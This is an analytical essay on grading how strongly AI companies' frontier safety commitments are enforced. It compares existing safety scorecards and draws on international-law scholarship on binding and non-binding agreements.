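# Grading how strongly frontier AI safety commitments are enforced

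## What AI companies have committed to, and what enforcing a commitment means

A frontier AI safety commitment is an AI company's public promise to take or avoid certain actions to reduce the risks of its most capable models. For example, a company might pledge to check whether a new model could help someone build a biological weapon, or to guard the model against theft. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced existing models. General-purpose models can do many kinds of tasks, such as writing software and answering chemistry questions.

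Most of these commitments are in safety frameworks, published documents that set out which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* are two of the best known. Meta recently renamed its framework the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, according to the references in *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026).

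How much anyone can rely on such a commitment depends on what backs it. Often that is only the company's word. Sometimes it is a law or a control on who can access the model. Researchers have also proposed hardware that would force a company to keep its commitment.

### How the commitments accumulated

The White House secured the first joint set of commitments, eight in all, from seven companies in July 2023, and fifteen companies had signed by the end of that year, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). The companies agreed to red-team their models (have people search for dangerous behaviour) and to share information about risks with one another and with governments. For security, they agreed to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could run) and to reward outsiders who report flaws.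 They also agreed to label AI-generated sound and images, report publicly on significant new models, research societal risks, and develop AI systems that help with problems like climate change and cancer.

An outsider can quickly check some of these commitments, such as whether a company has a bug bounty programme. It is hard to say what would count as breaking the last one.

The two texts also differ in scope. Where the July text mentioned particular models, it covered only those more powerful than the current industry frontier. The later text, which survives as the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, covers models more powerful than the best one the signing company has made so far. A company behind the industry frontier could therefore make its most powerful model yet, and only the later text would cover it. The signatories called the commitments voluntary and meant them to last until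 regulation covered the same issues.

Companies then started writing their own frameworks. Anthropic published its first on 19 September 2023. OpenAI followed on 18 December, according to the *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. Google DeepMind had one by mid-2024.

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments turned this practice into a joint pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen companies, including Chinese and Emirati ones, agreed to publish a framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, and to state in it the threshold at which a risk becomes intolerable. The strongest clause, in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, commits a company to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it cannot keep the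 risk below that threshold. Each company sets the threshold itself, with input from its home government and others "as appropriate".

Four more companies signed later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counts twelve published frameworks in December 2025, ten months after the French summit, which leaves eight of the twenty signatories without one. Nine of the twelve frameworks give conditions for halting a model's deployment and eight give conditions for halting its development, so several companies that published a framework left out part of the clause that made the Seoul text notable. The Seoul commitments set no penalty for failing to publish a framework or for omitting these conditions. Companies are still signing similar pledges. Six joined a White House accord in September 2026, which Duball's *White House, major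 AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes as a continuation of self-regulation.

### If a model can do X, the company will do Y

Most frameworks are built from if-then commitments. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, set out the form in a 2024 primer: if a model has capability X, the company must have safeguards Y in place, and it will delay release, or even development, until it does. Part of the appeal is political, because people who disagree about whether dangerous capabilities will arrive next year or never can accept the same text, which requires little beyond testing until the capability appears.

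The primer gives the example of a model that could coach someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise, to a substantial chance (say, more than 10 percent) of producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The company may deploy the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to extract that help, and may store the weights only where a terrorist group would be very unlikely to get them. If it cannot meet both conditions, it should neither deploy the model nor keep it.

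Nearly everything depends on whether the "if" condition has been met. Nobody can run the ideal experiment, in which novices try to build real weapons, so companies use easier tests instead. Anthropic (2026) reported on two and a half years under the first policy of this kind. Its models eventually passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. It applied the stricter safeguards anyway, in May 2025. It also concluded that some measures it had in mind for more capable models might be impossible for one company acting alone.

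When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it turned some of its unilateral promises into recommendations for the whole industry, as GovAI, an AI governance research centre, points out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The July 2026 version keeps that split and describes the goals in Anthropic's safety roadmap as public targets, not "hard commitments". The Carnegie primer had anticipated another way to loosen commitments, an escape clause that lets a company stop complying if a rival that ignores the rules is close to overtaking it.

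One safety framework can contain statements of very different strength. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of the frameworks and counted as a commitment any statement in which a company commits itself to a practice, at any strength from "must" to "may". It also makes sense to grade each statement separately, because a grade for a whole framework would average firm refusals with expressions of hope.

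*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) uses "commitment" more strictly, to mean that an actor has bound itself so that going back on its word is impossible or carries a penalty. A commitment is credible when others believe the actor will follow through. Many of the companies' statements are not commitments by this definition. Enforcement, meaning anything that prevents a breach or detects and penalizes it, would make them commitments.

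### Five questions about one pledge

An AI company might pledge, "We will not release a model that fails test T." People arguing about pledges like this often conflate five questions that have separate answers.

The quality of the content depends mostly on T, and a company that chooses its own test can choose an easy one. The pledge also needs to define "release", so that it is clear whether it covers a model that the company's own engineers use every day, or one that is available to only fifty selected customers. Small edits can change the content a good deal. Google DeepMind once illustrated a threshold for AI-driven research with a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace. Zhu found that a later version drops the number and refers only to substantial acceleration over historical rates.

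A company complies with a commitment when its conduct matches it, whatever the reason. If no model has ever failed test T, the company has a perfect record, but nobody has learned what it would do if its most valuable product failed.

If a model fails T on Friday and a rival plans a launch for Monday, enforcement is what stops the company from releasing the model anyway or makes it regret doing so. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. This procedure may work well, but all three bodies are part of OpenAI.

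A company can also escape a pledge more quietly by deleting it. Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments that Zhu traced between framework versions, 230 weakened the commitment, removed it, or moved it to a companion document or a list of non-binding recommendations. A pledge is weakly enforced if a company faces severe consequences for breaking it but none for withdrawing it the week before.

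The company might run T honestly, obey the result and publish nothing, in which case it complies but outsiders cannot confirm it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) distinguishes verification, which gives guarantees about what has happened so far, from enforcement, which extends them to the future. In practice the two depend on each other, because a fine for releasing a failing model deters little if only the company knows the score. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that outside assessments of whether companies follow their frameworks remain limited, partly because public information is scarce and no standardised external audits exist.

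A company may keep a demanding pledge, in full view and under threat of punishment, without making anyone safer. Another company may release an equally capable model that never took T, thieves may copy the weights of a model that stayed in the laboratory, or the harm may come from a danger T was not designed to find. Bengio and colleagues regard the effectiveness of the frameworks as uncertain, and consider it too early to judge in detail how the new legal requirements affect actual risk. A company can also break its pledge without any harm following, either by luck or because T measured the wrong thing.

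An enforcement grade rates how hard it is for a company to break or withdraw a commitment without being noticed or punished. It does not measure the commitment's overall value. If T were a trivial test and the company had no way to break or withdraw its commitment, the commitment would deserve a high enforcement grade but be worth very little.

### What can stand behind a commitment

Discussions of the subject commonly sort commitments into voluntary promises, access restrictions and technical guarantees.

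A voluntary promise is a commitment that the company can break or withdraw with no consequence beyond damage to its reputation and relationships. In its framework, for example, OpenAI promises, "We do not deploy models that reach a High capability threshold until" it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. If OpenAI deployed such a model anyway, staff might resign and customers might leave. Those consequences can be serious, but the promise doesn't oblige anyone to impose them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that no accountability mechanism was triggered in 2024 when OpenAI dissolved its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI far more capable than people, and senior safety researchers left.

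An access restriction limits who can use, copy or change a model, or what the model can reach. The operator maintains the restriction and can lift it. A common example is a company that keeps the weights on its own servers and answers requests only from customers it has vetted. Bengio and colleagues describe this kind of vetting, along with staged release to small groups of users, among the current methods of managing risk. Unlike a bare promise, such a restriction stops a stranger from using a model that failed T, but the company can still open the service to everyone by changing a setting. Filters that block dangerous questions are technical measures, but the company can turn them off too.

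A technical guarantee is a mechanism in hardware, cryptography or verified software that stops the company itself from breaking the commitment, under stated assumptions. The clearest example is still a proposal. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes devices that an owner could bind to a set of rules for a fixed period. Even the owner could not revoke the rules during that period, and the devices could prove to other parties that the owner had bound them. For the invented pledge, such chips could block a model from running for the public without a signed pass on T. The guarantee would depend heavily on its assumptions. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* acknowledges that a developer willing to break the rules openly could move its work to ordinary chips.

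None of these covers a legal duty, which is a commitment whose breach a court or regulator can punish. Legal duties need their own class because legislators have begun to attach penalties to documents that companies used to write at their own discretion. California's Senate Bill 53, in the passage that METR quotes, requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The company still drafts most of the content, but failing to follow it can now violate state law.

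Companies have responded by covering legal requirements in separate documents from their own policies. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices fit the new legal requirements in California and the European Union, and kept the Preparedness Framework for practices that go further. Anthropic likewise uses separate documents for legal requirements that exceed or differ from its own policy. Two similar sentences from one company may therefore differ in force depending on which document they appear in. A legal commitment is more than a voluntary promise because breaking it can bring a penalty, but it is not a guarantee, since a statute does not physically prevent a violation.

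One commitment can have several kinds of backing, as when a law requires a company to maintain an access restriction. No standard scale exists for comparing these kinds of backing, and the four classes do not form one. A law with a trivial fine may restrain a company less than a promise that its largest customers care about, and a lock built into a tenth of a company's chips leaves the rest unrestricted.

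## What existing scorecards measure and what they leave out

Several groups already score AI companies on safety. The four scorecards that are the most obvious candidates for an enforcement grade mostly measure what companies have published and how good it looks to experts. These scores are useful, but they give little indication of what would happen if a company broke a commitment. Each scorecard has a few items that come closer to measuring enforcement.

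### Ticking off the White House commitments

The most literal method is to check a list of promises one by one. Jennifer Wang and three co-authors did this in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* for the 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the original text, and searched for evidence that each company had met them. They counted only material that the company itself had published by the end of 2024, which excluded leaks, news reports and outside analyses.

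The average company met 53 percent of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest, meeting 25 of the 30 (83 percent), and Apple scored lowest, meeting four. Even yes-or-no scoring took judgment. Two authors separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 76 percent of them, and the whole group settled the rest. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, though two people choosing yes or no at random would agree about half the time. They trace much of the disagreement to the commitments' vague wording.

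Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 percent and 11 companies at zero. (The detailed tables imply an average of 23 percent because they give Palantir full marks by default, since it does not develop frontier models. The 17 percent figure counts Palantir as a zero.) They scored highest, at 92 percent, on watermarking and other ways of tracing AI-generated sound and images. Several companies earned full marks there because they make no models that produce sound or images, so full marks can mean that a commitment did not apply to a company.

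A zero is just as ambiguous. It means that the search did not find enough published evidence, and the company may still be doing the work. Salesforce, for instance, sells services that detect insider threats, but it got no point for having an insider threat programme because it had published nothing showing that it used one to protect its AI systems, though it may well do so. Companies also have a decent reason not to publish everything about how they guard their weights, since that would help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this, but reply that at least one company met each of the three indicators on weight security, so the others could probably disclose more without much danger.

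OpenAI's score of 83 percent shows that it published evidence of doing most of what it had promised, on one reasonable reading of the promises. This is evidence of compliance but hardly of enforcement, because the White House attached no penalties and set up no way to monitor whether companies followed through. Some points also reward things companies would do anyway. For example, all 16 companies report what their models can do, which helps them market the models.

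Companies that signed the commitments in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, and those that signed that September averaged 45 percent. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence before the cut-off, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' business practices already suited the commitments better. If they are right, the highest-scoring companies may have had to change least. The study cannot settle this, because it did not measure what the companies were doing before they signed.

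### Grading the frameworks themselves

Safety frameworks are harder to assess with a checklist because each company writes its own and no two make the same promises. When only four companies had published one, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposed grading each framework from A (gold standard) to F (substandard) on seven criteria, with 21 indicators to guide the grader.

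Two criteria concern effectiveness: whether the framework would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it, and whether it would still work if some tests or safeguards failed. Three concern adherence: whether the company can feasibly do what it says, whether its staff are likely to comply, and whether the people responsible have enough resources and independence. Alaga and colleagues group the last two, transparency and external scrutiny, under assurance. Experts could assign the grades in a survey or in a Delphi study, where they grade, discuss one another's reasons and grade again. Auditors with access to confidential information could also use the rubric. Alaga and colleagues grade only hypothetical frameworks, as an illustration, so the paper contains no results for real companies.

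The compliance criterion looks most like a measure of enforcement, but the incentives it grades act on employees rather than on the company. A grader checks whether the company has made someone responsible for the framework, monitors adherence, has separate people oversee the work, and rewards staff who comply and disciplines or financially penalizes those who don't. A company could cut a manager's bonus for skipping a safety test, earn a good grade for doing so, and then abolish the test, and no one could punish the company.

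The rubric also treats regular revision as a sign of a robust framework. That is sensible while the science is moving so quickly, but none of the indicators covers who could stop a revision that weakens the framework. The external scrutiny criterion comes closest, since it rewards expert reviews whenever a framework changes and regular audits of how the company implements it. An A on that criterion would mean that outsiders are likely to notice a breach, but not that the breach would have consequences.

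Alaga and colleagues list six limitations of their rubric. It can show a company what to improve but not how, its criteria are hard to measure objectively, and few people have the expertise to apply it. The criteria are also probably incomplete, the middle grades are hard to tell apart, and the rubric doesn't weight criteria by importance. Because the criteria are unweighted, they advise against a single overall grade. A framework with an F for both effectiveness criteria would not deserve praise, even if it had an A for everything else.

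### Scores for twelve real frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the AI risk management nonprofit SaferAI, scores twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The scores are based only on the frameworks themselves. Each criterion is scored from 0 percent, if the framework never mentions it, to 100 percent, if the framework covers it to the highest possible standard. Firm wording such as "we will" earns more than "we may consider".

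The scores are low, with a median of 18 percent. Anthropic scores highest at 34 percent, followed by OpenAI at 33, and Cohere scores lowest at 8. Stelling and colleagues chose an aspirational benchmark, so a low score partly reflects how young the field is. To see what is already feasible, they calculated what a company would score if it copied the best-scoring framework on every criterion.

| Dimension | Median | Best single company | Best of every framework combined |
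|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 28% (39% in the summary) |
| Risk treatment | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |

The latest version gives two figures for risk analysis. Its results tables give the imaginary company 28 percent on risk analysis and 51 percent overall, while its summary still gives 39 and 54. The 28 percent is hard to reconcile with the method, which combines the companies' best scores. It exactly matches OpenAI's own score, yet G42, an Emirati company, scores 90 percent on a risk analysis criterion where OpenAI scores 10, so the combined score should be higher than OpenAI's. With either figure, risk analysis is where the industry has least to copy, and governance is where most companies fall furthest short of what others have already put in writing.

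The governance criteria are the most relevant to enforcement. OpenAI scores 90 percent for board oversight, because its board can reverse decisions, and 90 percent for its Safety Advisory Group. G42 scores 90 percent for promising annual external audits. Anthropic scores 75 percent for roughly annual outside reviews, which cover whether it followed its procedures but not whether the procedures worked. All twelve companies score zero on committing to let external evaluators write their reports without interference, a commitment that would make outside checks much more useful.

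A high governance score means the company has described people who could object to a bad decision, and perhaps some who could overturn it. But the company chose all of these arrangements, and it can rewrite the document that describes them.

During Stelling and colleagues' study, xAI and Google DeepMind both issued new versions of their frameworks, and some of the changes made commitments vaguer or more discretionary without a clear justification. Google DeepMind, for example, replaced the names of three internal councils that could be involved in governance with the phrase "appropriate governance function". Without a log of changes and the reasons for them, an outsider cannot easily tell whether a company has learned something or is backing away from its commitments. Anthropic also dropped commitments in early 2026, but it explained why at length. Scores on the affected criteria fell by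 a few points, which was the only consequence the scorecard could impose.

A high score may also reflect a promise that was easy to make. Companies outside the five that Stelling and colleagues count as leading in model capabilities hold the highest score on 24 of the 65 criteria. They suggest that the leaders could learn from these companies, but also that companies further from the frontier can publish ambitious promises more easily because they face less pressure to act on them. Stelling and colleagues also disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third overall.

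They conclude that current frameworks may work better as a company's internal tools than as a way for outsiders to hold it to account.

### Letter grades from a panel of experts

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest of the four scorecards. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, publishes it about twice a year. The Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing.

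The Institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026, including company documents, test results, journalism and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts gave letter grades in the domains they knew about. They graded against absolute standards and decided how much each indicator should count. The Institute averaged their grades within each domain, then averaged the domain grades.

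Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, with 2.66 points on a scale where an A is worth 4. OpenAI had 2.28 points (a C in the table of grades, a C+ in the text), and Google DeepMind got a C with 2.01. Meta got a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The highest grade in any domain was Anthropic's B+ for information sharing. No company scored above a D+ in existential safety, which concerns plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

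The Institute's scorecard comes closest of the four to judging enforcement directly. The Institute concludes that the companies' frameworks have "weak teeth" because they sometimes lack measurable thresholds, independent audits or clear decision-making authority. It also says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. One indicator is whether a company's legal structure includes enforceable commitments to put safety ahead of profit.

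That indicator is one of four in its domain, and the domain is one of six. If the reviewers weighted the four equally, it would make up about 4 percent of the overall grade. Outsiders can't check how much it counted, because the reviewers graded whole domains and the Institute keeps their individual grades confidential. Other indicators cover how a company's models perform on safety benchmarks, whether it completed the Institute's survey, and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. These may all be good things to do, but a company that does them remains just as free to break its other promises.

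The Index treats law differently from how an enforcement grade would. The Institute gives its reviewers summaries of the relevant European, American and Chinese rules, but only as background. It says the ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud largely reflect Chinese regulation "rather than independent safety leadership". That is a fair criticism in a measure of responsibility. But an enforcement grade measures what a company can get away with, so it should give more weight to regulation the state actually applies than to safety leadership the company can abandon.

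The Index has one clear advantage over the two other scorecards with real results: its reviewers can take a company's conduct into account. They found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper, for example, but the Institute says Meta undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which a scorer who read only the policy would have missed.

### One company, three scores

Several companies appear in more than one scorecard. The table compares the results of Wang and colleagues with those of Stelling and colleagues and the Future of Life Institute. For Google, the last two columns refer to Google DeepMind.

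| Company | White House indicators met (end of 2024) | Framework score (2025) | Overall grade (mid-2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | not graded |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | not graded |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | not graded |
| xAI | did not sign | 16% | F |

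Anthropic's scores of 80 percent and 34 percent differ because they use different standards, not because Anthropic got worse. It earned the 80 percent by publishing something adequate on most of a list of fairly general promises. The 34 percent comes from comparing its framework with an ideal that borrows from industries with decades of experience. Neither score measures how likely Anthropic is to keep a given commitment.

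The scorecards rank the companies in a broadly similar order, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the scorecards were independent, because the scorers rely on many of the same company documents. SaferAI also supplied the Institute's indicators for safety frameworks and much of the evidence, although the Institute's own reviewers assigned the grades.

### What public documents can't show

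A scorer who works only from company documents will give no credit to a company that obeys test T without publishing a pledge, but will give credit to one that publishes a detailed pledge to obey it and then ignores the pledge. More careful scoring would not help, because two companies with identical documents must get identical scores, whatever they do in private and whatever would happen to them if they broke the pledge.

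Stelling and colleagues score what a company's framework says, so xAI shares the top score of 75 percent on their criterion for disclosing risk information to the public. Yet they point out that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the usual summary of a model's capabilities and test results, despite a commitment in its framework to share evaluation results. Wang and colleagues give credit for a relevant step even if the company also does something that works against it. They give Meta the point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

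The scorers know about these problems and have reasons for accepting them. Wang and colleagues argue that it is fair to judge the companies on what they disclose, because they made their promises in public and say they support transparency. Leaving out leaks and press reports also lets each company control its own score. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required the companies to publish anything.

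SaferAI used to count every public document but now assesses only the frameworks. A research paper or model card may describe something a company did once, whereas in a framework the company states what it will keep doing. Large companies also publish more, which would give them an advantage if every document counted. Stelling and colleagues chose practices they think companies ought to document publicly, so they consider missing documentation a failing. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot verify individual company claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It does not try to assess how well companies protect their model weights, because companies rarely disclose this.

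These are good reasons if the aim is to reward transparency. For grading enforcement, it is worse to credit a promise that nobody enforces than to give no credit for a safeguard that outsiders have never heard of, because people may rely on the promise but cannot rely on the unknown safeguard. Missing a safeguard does limited harm, most of which a scorer could avoid by recording "no evidence" separately from "no safeguard". Scorecards can even encourage unenforced promises. Stelling and colleagues warn that public assessment may lead companies to make strong commitments mainly for their reputation. Audits with inside access would help with both errors, but they would show only whether a company had kept its promise, not what would have stopped it from breaking it.

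Some of the missing information is already public in statutes, corporate charters, contracts and court records, which a scorer won't find by reading a safety framework. For any sentence in a framework, someone could look up who can punish the company for breaking it and who can stop the company from deleting it. In the four scorecards, only the Institute's indicator on company structure comes close to measuring this, and it covers the company as a whole rather than each commitment.

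## What international law teaches about binding and non-binding commitments

Governments make promises to one another, but no world police force enforces them. International lawyers and political scientists therefore have long practice in telling strong promises from weak ones. They agree fairly well on how to describe the differences, but much less on whether those differences change what governments do. Their dispute shows how easily a good record of kept promises can mislead anyone who grades them.

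### Obligation, precision and delegation

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) sets out a standard way to describe international agreements by their obligation, precision and delegation. Each can be high, low or anywhere in between.

Obligation is how firmly a rule legally binds the parties. It is highest when they accept an unconditional duty and show through the wording and formalities that they intend it as law, and lowest when they explicitly say they don't. The White House accord of September 2026, which a headline called "morally binding", would rank near the low end.

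Precision is how clearly the text specifies what the parties must do. A highly precise rule leaves only narrow questions of interpretation, while a very imprecise one makes it impossible to tell whether a party has complied.

Delegation is how much authority the parties give outsiders to interpret and apply the rules and to settle disputes. It is highest where a court can issue binding rulings and private people can bring cases, and lowest where the parties only bargain with one another. The parties can also give outsiders authority to write further rules or monitor conduct, which ranges from issuing binding regulations to hosting a forum for talks.

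| Agreement | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property | High | High | High |
| 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water | High | High | Almost none |
| 1975 Helsinki Final Act, an East-West declaration on security and cooperation | None | Moderate | Little |

The states that signed the Helsinki Final Act specified that it could not be registered with the United Nations as a treaty, which signalled that it was not binding under international law. The test ban is legally binding, but no court or agency has authority to rule on whether a state has broken it.

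A binding agreement can still impose only weak obligations. Most arms control agreements copy a clause from the test ban treaty that lets a state withdraw if it decides for itself that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. The escape clause that the Carnegie primer anticipated for AI companies would be just as weak if the company decided when it applied. Other treaties oblige a state only to "endeavor" to do something, or to act after considering its own priorities. Conversely, some United Nations declarations use the language of firm duty even though the body that adopted them had no power to make law.

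Precision matters most where delegation is low, because the party that made the promise also interprets it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires its parties to pursue disarmament negotiations "in good faith", and each government can decide for itself that it is doing so. Precision matters less when a court interprets the rule. American competition law bans conspiracies "in restraint of trade", a very vague phrase that judges have turned into a detailed body of rules. Governments can also use precision to limit the power of outsiders who interpret the rules. In the 1998 negotiations over the International Criminal Court's charter, the United States pressed for exact definitions of each crime to leave the court little room for judgment.

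*The Concept of International Delegation* concludes that precision can count towards both high legalization and low delegation. Simply adding up scores for the three properties would hide this. A precise rule is also not always stricter than a vague one. In an example from Abbott and colleagues, a sign saying "drive slowly" may slow drivers who normally travel at 50 miles per hour more than a 55-mile-per-hour limit would.

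Delegation is also less common in treaties than one might expect. In *The Continent of International Law*, Koremenos (2016) examined a random sample of agreements registered with the United Nations and found that about half have no provision for resolving disputes. Fewer than a third of the environmental agreements have one, compared with about twice that share of the human rights agreements. A government can therefore bind itself legally without authorizing anyone else to decide whether it has complied.

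Abbott and colleagues rank the eight combinations of high and low values for three properties, giving the most weight to obligation, then delegation, then precision. But they warn readers not to treat the ranking as a strict order. It is fairly clear at the top, where a binding text backed by a court ranks above a binding text without one. It becomes guesswork in the middle, where they cannot say in general whether a vague treaty is more or less legalized than a precise, non-binding plan that a weak agency helps to carry out. Reducing each property to high or low also loses information. The Helsinki Final Act, for example, is moderately precise in their discussion but "high" in the ranking.

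By design, the scheme does not record whether states obey the rules, because if it did, nobody could use it to test whether legal form makes them obey. It also leaves out how demanding the rules are, since a non-binding declaration and a treaty can require exactly the same conduct.

### Why governments choose promises that do not bind

Raustiala (2005), in *Form and Substance in International Agreements*, separates an agreement's legal form (binding or not) from its substance (how much change it requires) and its structure for review (who monitors and punishes the parties). A binding treaty that merely ratifies what everyone already does, and creates nobody to check it, may require less change than a non-binding accord. Abbott and colleagues set substance aside, but negotiators can trade it against form.

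In *International Soft Law*, Guzman and Meyer (2010) ask why governments negotiate texts and then declare them non-binding, a practice that produces what lawyers call soft law. One answer is that some agreements don't need to be legally binding. Once 27 maritime authorities have agreed on a common procedure for inspecting ships, none gains much by departing from it, and a memorandum takes less paperwork than a treaty.

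Another answer is that punishing a state usually destroys value. When a company breaks a contract, a court can make it pay damages to the other party, so the money is only transferred. A state that breaks a treaty usually loses reputation or suffers retaliation, without an equal gain for its partner. Hard law deters more breaches than soft law, but it destroys more value when a breach happens anyway.

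An example with invented numbers shows how this can favour soft law. Suppose two governments would together lose 100 from a breach. Under a non-binding accord, the chance of a breach is 20 percent and the resulting penalties would destroy a further 10, so the expected loss is 0.20 × 110 = 22. A treaty lowers the chance to 15 percent but raises the loss from penalties to 60, so the expected loss is 0.15 × 160 = 24 and the governments do better with the accord. If the treaty lowered the chance to 10 percent, the expected loss would fall to 16 and they should sign it.

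Soft law also makes rules easier to change. A state may break a rule to exploit partners who keep it, or because the rule no longer works well and it hopes others will adopt the change. In either case, the consequences are less severe when the commitment is weaker. Guzman and Meyer expect governments to choose soft law when they gain more from useful unilateral amendments than they lose to opportunism. AI companies defend frequent revision of their frameworks on similar grounds. Zhu found that most changes weakened, removed or relocated existing commitments, but that doesn't show whether the companies were fixing bad rules or acting opportunistically.

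Their last explanation concerns international tribunals. A ruling usually binds only the parties to the case, but it changes what every other state expects the rule to mean. Governments that want closer cooperation can set up a tribunal and let its rulings influence states that would never have agreed to a stricter treaty.

Raustiala's argument that states trade form for substance bears most directly on enforcement grades. He argues that a state should be willing to promise more in a non-binding text, and therefore expects soft law to change behaviour more than hard law in many circumstances. Guzman and Meyer agree, although they think hard law has the greater effect when everything else is equal.

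Case studies offer some support. *The Implementation and Effectiveness of International Environmental Commitments* (1998), edited by Victor, Raustiala and Skolnikoff, includes a case study of North Sea pollution. The coastal states already had binding conventions, but progress under them was slow. In 1987 their ministers issued a non-binding declaration that aimed to cut discharges of nutrients and hazardous substances by about half by 1995. The declaration produced faster action than the conventions had, though several countries missed the nitrogen target. The ministers met repeatedly, compared national results and could be embarrassed by them, so the declaration was subject to a good deal of review even though it had no legal force.

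*Commitment and Compliance*, a 2000 collection edited by Dinah Shelton, covers a non-binding United Nations resolution against fishing the high seas with very large drift nets. The main fishing states largely stopped the practice, but they also had reason to fear trade sanctions under American law. A grade based only on the resolution's text would have missed this threat, which was the strongest means of enforcement.

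Such cases show what soft law can achieve but not how often it succeeds, and it sometimes disappoints. In 2010 the World Health Organization adopted a voluntary code on recruiting health workers from other countries. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice on the international recruitment* reports how informed people in four wealthy countries judged the code's effects four years later. Most said it had brought no significant change in policy or regulation. An earlier round at eleven months had found much the same.

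### Whether governments keep binding promises

The legal scholar Louis Henkin wrote that nations observe "almost all of their obligations almost all of the time". Chayes and Chayes (1993) broadly share his outlook, but *On Compliance* points out that nobody has ever produced evidence for this and that it would be hard to know what to count. For example, Iraq invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and it is unclear how many acts of compliance that represents.

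Their working assumption is that governments tend to comply, and they give three reasons why this is plausible. Reassessing whether each promise is still worthwhile takes a lot of time and effort, so officials tend to follow the existing rule. Governments also negotiate treaties at length and rarely sign one that ignores their interests. Finally, most officials feel some duty to obey the law.

If that is right, most breaches are not calculated. Chayes and Chayes trace them to ambiguous wording, a lack of money or skill, and the time that large social and economic changes take. A government can simply order an end to its own nuclear tests, but to cut sulphur emissions it has to pass laws, train inspectors and change how power stations run, and it may fail despite an honest effort.

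They therefore favour clearer procedures for settling disputes, technical and financial help, and more openness over sanctions, which they consider costly, hard to organise and of doubtful use. An AI company that promises to secure its models against the best-resourced spies might also fail for lack of ability, which a fine would do little to fix.

Chayes and Chayes use the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty to show how much ambiguity can conceal. The treaty limited the testing of missile defences. In the 1980s the United States wanted to develop a space-based defence, and Congress insisted that tests stay within the treaty's traditional meaning. The Defense Department set up a legal unit, nominally independent of the programme, to check every proposed test against detailed internal rules. Chayes and Chayes say that the unit applied those rules conscientiously. But the rules were secret,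 no Soviet lawyer had approved them, and they relied on some design limits that outsiders could not see. The Americans would probably have rejected the same assurance from the Soviet side. An AI company's internal safety board can be just as diligent and still give outsiders little to rely on.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is generally good and that enforcement has had little to do with it, but deny that this makes enforcement unimportant. For comparison, a school board member might attend concerts in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by 75 percent, and conclude that rehearsals are useless because both orchestras make few mistakes. But the orchestra with fewer rehearsals may have chosen easier music.

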